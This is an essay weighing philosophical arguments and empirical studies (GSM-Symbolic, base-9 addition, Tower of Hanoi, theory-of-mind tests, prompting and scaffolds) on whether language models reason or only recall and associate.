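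One way to tell associative transitions between thoughts from reasoned ones is to look at what can change them. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a fish dish, and vomit, and afterwards the smell makes you feel sick. Learning that somebody had poisoned that plate gives you a good reason not to blame lutefisk, but the smell still makes you feel sick. Associations respond to two kinds of conditioning. In extinction, the link fades because one thing keeps occurring without the other, as when a dog that salivates at a bell hears it many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, the link changes because one thing now occurs with something of the opposite value, such as a punishment instead of a reward. If these methods can change a transition directly and reasons can't, the transition is probably associative.

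They then consider ways to change what a language model does. They liken further pretraining to extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously", but after training on Wikipedia it is more likely to continue it with something like "peacefully". They liken reinforcement learning from human feedback to counterconditioning, since low ratings discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Raising a model's temperature makes less probable tokens come up more often, but they don't count this as changing a transition directly, and compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain.

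If you give a model the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 in a chat and ask what goes with 4, it can answer 9, apparently because it has picked up the rule 2x + 1. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they assume that any beliefs a model has are in its weights, which don't change during a chat. On that assumption, nothing you tell the model in a chat can become a belief, and a fact that it doesn't believe can't be its reason for changing an answer. They also consider whether a chat might change answers rationally by directing the model's attention. They reply that directing attention is rational only when an inference controls it, so to tell whether the change is rational, we would already have to know whether models make inferences.

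If the proposal is taken as a prediction about behaviour, models should act like the person who can't face lutefisk. Explaining why an answer is wrong should have little effect, while repetition, similar wording and reward should have a lot. Experimenters could test this by giving a model a good reason to change its answer, then a bad reason in almost the same words, and seeing whether it responds only to the good one. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager don't rely on such a test, because they hold that no change of answer during a chat is rational, however sensible it looks. Their case therefore depends heavily on the point about weights.

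A language model's weights stay fixed during a chat, but this seems too weak a reason to conclude that the model merely associates. Those who make this argument count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A passing judgement could be a state of the network's internal activity, which changes with every token. Human amnesia suggests the same. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could hold a conversation and do crossword puzzles. Nobody concludes from his forgetting that he was merely associating.

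Their account of training is open to a similar doubt. A teacher who marks hundreds of multiplications right or wrong also uses reward and correction, and the pupil may end up with a procedure for multiplying. How somebody acquired a habit of thought doesn't tell us whether the habit is associative. They do avoid the cruder argument that a neural network can only associate because it consists of weighted connections, and they recognise that such a network might still make inferences. The cruder argument would also apply to brains, which are networks of connections too.

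### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's conversation machine raises the different question of whether the right behaviour could ever be enough for thinking. Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

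Block imagines a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers start with every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is a finite list because English has a finite number of words. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which the second party always says something sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the hour.

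Block imagines a machine that can respond sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that this person is good at chess.

Behaviour is therefore not logically sufficient for thinking, even if it includes everything a system would have said in other conversations. A claim about what intelligence *is* should hold in imaginary cases too, so it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He seems to need a broad notion of behaviour for this, because the machine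 is designed to type replies as sensible as a person's.

The example doesn't show that any actual language model works like this. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

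The observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine of this kind could keep going. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second of talk then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2¹⁶·⁷, or roughly 100,000. A memory of $M$ bits can cover at most

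$$t = \frac{\log_2 M}{16.7} \text{ seconds}.$$

Shieber found that a memory the size of the universe, packed far more densely than physics is likely to allow, would run out after about 37 seconds. Once he allowed for the time signals take to cross the memory, the figure fell to about 27 seconds. By the same formula, a network with a trillion 16-bit weights could cover less than three seconds.

A chatbot that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up can't have stored a reply to everything people might say, so it must produce its replies in some more compact way. In a shorter article for AI researchers, Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal whether the further conditions for intelligence hold.

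This rules out a complete table, but not every kind of mimicry. Block also imagined a machine that combines a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and asking "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A language model could be a far better collection of stored patterns and shortcuts, and we can't determine from calculations about memory whether it is.

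Block argues that his machine doesn't think because of where it gets its replies, not because it consists of unthinking parts. He cites psychological experiments as overwhelming evidence that people don't get their replies that way, so rewording his argument to be about neurons doesn't make it exclude human thought. With language models too, we would need to find out where the replies come from.

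### Arguments from the mechanism

Others hold that we already know enough about how language models work to rule out reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, collects definitions of reasoning, most of which describe thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He argues that these definitions don't fit the computation in a transformer, the type of network most language models use.

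Højer describes a language model's function from text to next-token probabilities as a Markov kernel. In a Markov process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state, not on how the process got there. A language model's present state is its current input text, up to some maximum length.

He then asks what logical reasoning would look like in such a system. Suppose $x$ is a problem and $t(x)$ is the same problem in different words, with its logic unchanged. The model's probabilities should hardly change:

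$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\kappa_\theta$ is the kernel, and $V$ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule of logic, the model should also have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of continuing $x$ with $y$. In a perfectly logical system, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ would both be zero. Training doesn't guarantee that either is small, and Højer cites experiments in which models give inconsistent answers. He concludes that whatever logic a model displays comes from regularities in its training data. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in its statistical sense, roughly prediction from data.

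Describing a language model as a Markov chain gives very little support to the conclusion that it doesn't reason. The present state includes the whole of the current input, so it includes the question the model is answering. A pocket calculator's outputs also depend only on its present state, and it multiplies correctly. A network that memorized a multiplication table and one that learned to multiply could have the same transition probabilities for every product in the table, because those probabilities don't specify how the network computes its outputs. We could describe a brain in much the same way, as a system whose complete physical state now determines the probabilities of its next state, so if such a description ruled out reasoning, it would rule it out for people too.

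Højer's measures of consistency are more useful, and they don't depend on the Markov description. But people also give inconsistent answers. Højer takes the principle of invariance partly from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people choose differently between two medical programmes when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Requiring $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to be exactly zero would therefore mean that nobody reasons. If small values are enough, researchers have to measure them, because a definition can't settle the result in advance. Højer plans experiments with small transformers, trained on artificial data whose logical structure he can control.

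In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about abduction, which is inference from an effect to a possible cause. Seeing a wet lawn and supposing that it rained is an example. They argue that language models generate text according to learned probabilities and only appear to perform abduction.

One of their examples is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened engine oil and picks the battery as more likely, as a mechanic might. But they think the model has no grasp of cars and is stringing together probable sentences, having absorbed many explanations of car trouble during training. They draw a similar contrast with smoke, where a person infers that there is a real fire and a model predicts the word "fire".

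The car example doesn't show which of the two views is right, because a system that had worked out the most likely cause would give the same answer. And if a stochastic core ruled out abduction, it would rule it out in people too. Neurons are noisy, and the same stimulus may make a cell fire on one occasion and not on the next. The mechanic's diagnosis comes from billions of such events in a brain that has absorbed many other people's explanations of car trouble, but we still accept that the mechanic is really looking for a cause.

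Floridi and colleagues are more persuasive when they say that models generate hypotheses without checking them. A mechanic in a garage can test the battery or admit to having no idea, whereas a model on its own tends to offer some explanation even when it has no good one, and may invent a study to support it. But a mechanic who gives advice over the phone can't test the battery either, and is still reasoning. Floridi and colleagues treat tools that let a model check its answers as proof that the model couldn't check them alone. That is fair about the model alone, but software that runs such checks for it may supply part of what they think is missing.

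They also discuss the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have learned the pattern from many similar examples and may fail if the format changes slightly, while a person would adapt. Appealing to similar examples in secret training data could explain away any success, but experiments can test the claim about altered formats. Much of the evidence they mention comes from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether later models fail in the same way.

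### Meaning something by one's words

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have these intentions.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention helps to settle what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model can't intend either meaning, because it has learned from text alone and so has no information about the things the words refer to.

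A common reply is that models borrow the meanings of words from the people who use them. You can refer to Aristotle without having met him because you use the name as other people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing sometimes works, for instance when someone merely repeats a sentence they overheard. But English speakers use "bat" for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, so deferring to English speakers in general doesn't settle which one a new sentence is about.

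The best reply is that something inside the model may settle what "bat" refers to. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, "baseball" earlier in the text removes the animal features from the vector for "bat", and the model goes on to mention a pitcher and not a cave. The resulting state does at least part of what Sita's intention does. Whether it *is* an intention depends on what else an intention requires. It also seems wrong to say that a model trained on text has no information about bats, since text contains so much, including that one kind of bat hangs upside down and the other is usually made of wood.

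A description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention an intention to refer to a flying mammal, but she has one. So we can't conclude that a model has no intentions just because a description of its vectors and weights doesn't mention any.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that what models write is meaningless, it doesn't follow that models don't think. A chimpanzee can work out how to reach a banana without producing a meaningful sentence. To reach that conclusion from meaningless outputs, one would have to rely on the claim that models lack the beliefs and intentions that give words their meaning. But anyone who could establish that claim would already have a strong case against thinking in language models, without the argument about meaning.

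## Controlled tests that separate reasoning from recall

A teacher who suspects a pupil has memorised the answers to some exercises can change the numbers. If the pupil still gets them right, memory can't be the whole explanation. Researchers test language models in much the same way, by taking a kind of problem that models solve well, keeping its logic, and changing something a system relying on memory would need.

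If a model is only mimicking, its accuracy should drop on the new version of a problem. A model that reasons should do about as well as before, provided the new version is no harder. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over whether it is harder.

Three well-known studies each changed either the numbers and wording of a problem, its rules, or its size. They tested models from 2023 to early 2025, which developers have since replaced, so the scores don't show what current models can do. But people on both sides of the debate still rely on the inferences in these studies.

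### New numbers and an irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. It has been a popular benchmark for years, so its questions may have ended up in models' training data, a problem called contamination. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic wouldn't get harder. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, usually with eight worked examples in the prompt.

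For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation.

They also point to the spread between versions. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, differed by more than 12 percentage points, and those of Phi-3.5-mini by about 15. They would not expect this from "a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". But suppose a model gets each question right with probability 0.8, whatever the names and numbers are. Its score on 100 questions will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

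$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four percentage points. Across 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. A spread of 12 or 15 points is therefore no sign that particular numbers threw the model off. It is harder to put the result for 21 of 25 models down to luck, although the original questions might just be slightly easier than their variants.

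Another experiment added clauses to math problems. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, for a total of $18. Accuracy fell with each addition, as it would for most people. Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on the increasing rate of decline, but concede that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

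The best-known problem in GSM-Symbolic includes a clause that doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model did worse on a set of problems like this, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65%. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

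Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi mistake fits this, since "but five of them" in a school problem usually introduces something to subtract. However, pupils pick up the same habit. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children answered by combining the two numbers. They could add, but had learned to use every number in a word problem. We would need to give the kiwi problem to pupils to know how unusual the models' mistake is.

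### Addition in base 9

We normally write numbers in base 10, where the places stand for ones, tens and hundreds. In base 9 they stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and the digits run from 0 to 8. You add in the same way, except that you carry when a column reaches nine. So 47 + 36 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 7 and 6 make thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so you write 4 and carry 1. A model with a general method of addition should get both right, while one that has learned only base-10 patterns should fail in base 9.

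Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2 a thousand two-digit sums in each of several bases. A model might fail because it hasn't understood the instruction, so they also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given one. They call these comprehension checks. GPT-4 got the following percentages right when they asked it to think step by step:

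| Base | Comprehension check | Sums, no worked examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

The other three models got less than 10% of the base-9 sums right without worked examples.

Addition was one of 11 tasks. In another, the models had to predict the output of programs in a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Its accuracy at judging whether a conclusion followed from premises fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. PaLM-2, however, placed objects on a map more accurately when north and south were swapped, perhaps because some plotting software draws the vertical axis upside down.

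Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but often also relied on narrow procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. They base the first conclusion on the models mostly doing better than chance on the altered tasks. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

GPT-4's results in different number bases are good evidence that it was partly reciting. It added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those bases turn up more often in text, and it's hard to see why adding in base 16 would be easier for any other reason.

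The results with worked examples suggest the opposite. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. They could have supplied very few of the answers, since there are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, and they didn't change the model's weights. GPT-4 must already have been able to do something close to base-9 addition, even though it mostly failed when asked without examples.

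Wu and colleagues use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they actually do on an occasion, with limited time and attention. They suspect that people have the competence to cope with new conditions, even if they need extra time to show it. They think models may lack some of this competence, because a performance gap between number bases remained after 16 examples. But they did not test any people, and if people are allowed extra time before their competence is judged, models should be allowed something similar.

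They also acknowledge that they couldn't always match the difficulty of the two versions. Base 11 has an extra digit. A musician naming the fifth note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. The tests may also overstate the models' reasoning ability, since nobody outside the companies knows how much base-9 arithmetic was in the training data.

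### Puzzles of increasing size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. You have to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

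$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, so a system that understands it should, in principle, be able to solve the puzzle at any size.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The researchers all worked at Apple, and some had also worked on the kiwi problem. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

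Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without a long chain of thought, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek's plain model V3. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse.

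As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they wrote shorter ones and left most of their allowance unused. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because the web has fewer examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. They conclude that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

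### The dispute about the Apple paper

The paper got a great deal of press coverage, and within days *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in reply that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Alex Lawsen credits the reply mostly to the model Claude Opus.

One objection was that models failed on larger puzzles because they ran out of tokens to write the solution. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution for $n$ disks takes about $10(2^n - 1)$. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen need about 82,000. In an early version of the objection, Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected limit of 12 or 13 disks is well above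 the sizes at which most models' accuracy collapsed.

Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early. In a rerun posted on Twitter, a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Grading this as a failure to reason is a mistake. But Shojaee and colleagues replied, in an appendix to a revised version of their paper, that the models went wrong long before they reached their output limit. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. The researchers also dropped all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

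Other researchers have tested the objection. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun of the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. None of the answers reached it, so lack of room was not the main cause of the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule.

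A long solution also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each token is right with probability $p$, then all $T$ tokens are right with probability $p^T$, and Lawsen notes that even $p = 0.9999$ gives less than 37% over 10,000 tokens. Splitting the puzzle into short requests doesn't remove this problem, because every request has to succeed. The collapse may therefore reflect only a small, steady error rate.

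The results don't support this explanation. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect record with five disks was a 97% success rate. That works out at about one mistake in a thousand moves, and at that rate it would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle 78% of the time. But Shojaee and colleagues found that from eight disks up, almost none of the solutions in its chains of thought were correct. Mistakes must have become much more frequent as the puzzle grew. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed slightly earlier when the researchers set it to always take the most probable token.

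Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted models as failing those cases. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew them but defended their conclusion, arguing that the models already failed most of the time at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only solvable versions, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two, the setting in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs. The earlier failure is therefore evidence about particular models, not language models in general. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs, but a simple routine is enough for that. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back for the next, and this repeats for 197 crossings without an actor ever leaving their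 own agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where no such routine works.

The length of a solution is thus a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Lawsen makes the same point about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, although the grader would have accepted any. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a later study of the same four puzzles, treats solution length as only one of three properties that limit what a model can learn, along with the number of possible moves and how local the effect of each move is.

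Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare asking for one to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They are right that the result is weak evidence of reasoning, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. Still, writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake mostly tests careful execution, and people who reason well can also fail at that.

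### From failure to inability

Keller and Eisenmann use the Apple paper as an example of a general error, treating thought as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether. On that assumption, any task that people can do and a model can't would prove that the model doesn't think. They argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. Their criticism applies to many newspaper reports and perhaps to the paper's title, but Shojaee and colleagues' stated conclusion is about limits on reasoning, which is compatible with models doing some reasoning.

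Their other example concerns theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. In a common test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child or model has to say what this person thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate, and Ullman concluded that models probably have no theory of mind. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared if the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. The model had missed what the word "transparent" implies, and could often work out the person's belief once it had that information.

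But failures on close variants of a problem are still informative, though they are better evidence about how a model reached its earlier successes than about what it can't do. If GPT-3.5 gives the same answer whether the bag is opaque or transparent, its correct answer in the opaque case is much weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model might have been responding to a familiar story. Similarly, the answer of 185 kiwis raises the question of how the model solves problems in which the extra number does matter.

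Judging a model's failure also requires knowing how well people do on the same task. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game with four buttons that light up red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player tries the buttons between 2 and 15 times and then says which is the odd one out. The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing and close to the 67.8% that the best possible strategy would achieve.

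The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as the people. Guiomar and colleagues also measured two skills separately. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to try next. A single score, or a comparison only with a perfect player, would have hidden this difference. The Apple study compares models with one another and with perfect play, so it doesn't show how many people could write out 255 moves in the Tower of Hanoi without handling the disks.

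### From success to ability

A high score can reflect recall rather than reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the questions were easier that year, but the models scored lower. The likely reason is that the 2024 questions and solutions had been online long enough to get into the training data.

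Tests of theory of mind raise the same suspicion. GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief problems, which it had probably seen. Keller and Eisenmann describe two studies that used new problems instead. In one, researchers wrote a new set, and GPT-4 did better than chance but about 10 percentage points worse than people. In the other, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 false-belief problems, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Contamination may have inflated GPT-4's score on the published problems, but it can't account for all of it.

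A model can also answer new questions correctly by using a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the test for the wrong reasons. Language models' bias towards believable conclusions can act as a shortcut. If most of the valid conclusions in a logic test are also true, a model that accepts every conclusion it rates as true will do well. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in all four of their models, which were more likely to be right when the correct verdict matched the model's separate answer about whether the conclusion was true.

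Dismissing every success as memorisation would be equally mistaken. Keller and Eisenmann complain that some critics count a model's failures against it but attribute its successes to memory, although several studies have found that models generalise beyond their training data. GPT-4o's score hardly fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are not a good explanation of its results on them.

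### Designing a test that could go either way

Controlled tests soon become less reliable. Mirzadeh et al. and Wu et al. published their questions, so a newer model that adds well in base 9 may have been trained on such problems. Researchers can guard against this by keeping questions secret, as the ARC-AGI benchmarks do with some of their puzzles, or by testing the model on a rule invented after its training ended.

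Suppose we shuffle the meanings of the ten digits and tell the model the new meanings. There are more than 3.6 million ways to do this, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on the one we pick at random. If 3 and 8 swap meanings, for example, then 47 + 36 stands for forty-seven plus eighty-six. The sum is a hundred and thirty-three, which we now write as 188.

Wrong answers would be useful too. A model that answers 83 has ignored the new rule, while one that answers 128 has applied it but failed to carry, which is the kind of mistake a reasoner makes. To rule out a misunderstanding in the first case, we should check that the model can state what a single digit now means. We should also use sums in which the new rule changes the answer, since a model could get 12 + 45 right without using the rule.

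People would need to take the same test under the same conditions, with paper if the model may write out its working. If they also did much worse on it than on ordinary sums, a drop in the model's score would be weak evidence that it relies on recall rather than reasoning. The number of questions also matters. With 1,000 sums, chance moves a score of 80% by only one or two points, so a five-point drop would be meaningful, but with 100 sums it could be due to chance.

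Finally, both sides should state their predictions before the test. A sceptic might predict that accuracy will fall towards zero as more digits change their meaning, because the sums look less and less like ordinary ones. Someone who thinks the model has a general method might predict that accuracy will stay within a few points of the model's score on ordinary sums. Both sides would also have to agree on whether the model may run a program, since a few lines of code could translate the digits and do the addition.

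## How much of the result comes from the prompt or the scaffold

GPT-4 became much better at adding in base 9 when Wu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. A critic can credit the improvement to the people who wrote the examples, and a defender can reply that the examples drew out an ability GPT-4 already had. People have the same argument about scaffolds, which can give a model much more help because they can keep notes, run programs and discard failed attempts.

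How much of the result comes from the prompt or scaffold varies from case to case, so we have to look at what each one supplied. The model has nothing left to work out if the prompt contains the answer, but it still has to work out nearly everything if the prompt only asks it to take its time.

### Five words that raised arithmetic scores

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of 600 school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no worked examples, and the model got 17.7% of the problems right. Adding "Let's think step by step" after each question made the model write out some working first, and its score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the harder set that Mirzadeh and colleagues later altered, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Reasoning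 models now write out their working without being asked, and current models solve nearly all problems of this kind.

The phrase is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them or indicate which numbers to add. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases. Choosing the best one by its score would add at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, far too few to specify the answers to 600 problems.

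The step-by-step phrase can indicate what kind of text to write. The web has many questions followed by a bare answer and many followed by a worked solution, and the phrase makes a worked solution more likely. The results with other phrases fit this explanation. The model scored 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically" but 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", so the gain didn't come from adding just any words. Much smaller models gained little from the step-by-step phrase, as we would expect if the model has to supply the arithmetic.

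Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, calls the discovery remarkable but warns that it makes people too ready to see models as human-like. He explains prompts with worked examples as pattern completion. If a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", the most likely continuation of "crick, crack" is "cruck". In the same way, a prompt that sets up a pattern of step-by-step working will lead the model to continue it.

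This explains why the output has the form of a solution, but not why it so often ends in the right number. A system that had learned only the form would write plausible steps with wrong sums. Shanahan grants that large models may have acquired a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns, but says nothing guarantees that it will go from true premises to true conclusions. The argument that the result comes from the prompt is therefore weak here. GPT-3 could already do most of these problems in some sense, though that leaves open whether it reasoned and whether the written steps mattered.

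### Prompts that leak the answer

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans and found that he got most questions right when the questioner knew the answer, but fewer than one in ten when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and moved their heads when the count reached the right number. He then took the horse's role himself, tapping while other people thought of a number and stopping when their heads moved.

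The horse Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof until the questioner's posture changed. The questioner did the arithmetic and moved at a different tap for each answer. "Let's think step by step" can't give away answers like this because it is the same for every question, but other prompts can. Suppose someone asks a model for 47 × 36, gets the answer 1,682, and types "Are you sure?" The model then corrects itself to 1,692. If this person asks only after wrong answers, the question signals that the answer was wrong. We can control for this much as Pfungst did with Hans, by asking the same question after right answers too, or by having someone who doesn't know the answers run the conversation.

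Scaffolds can leak answers as well. A scaffold that lets a model retry until its output matches the answer key will eventually record a success even if the model is guessing.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

A recent dispute about scaffolds concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure progress towards general intelligence. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation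 considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

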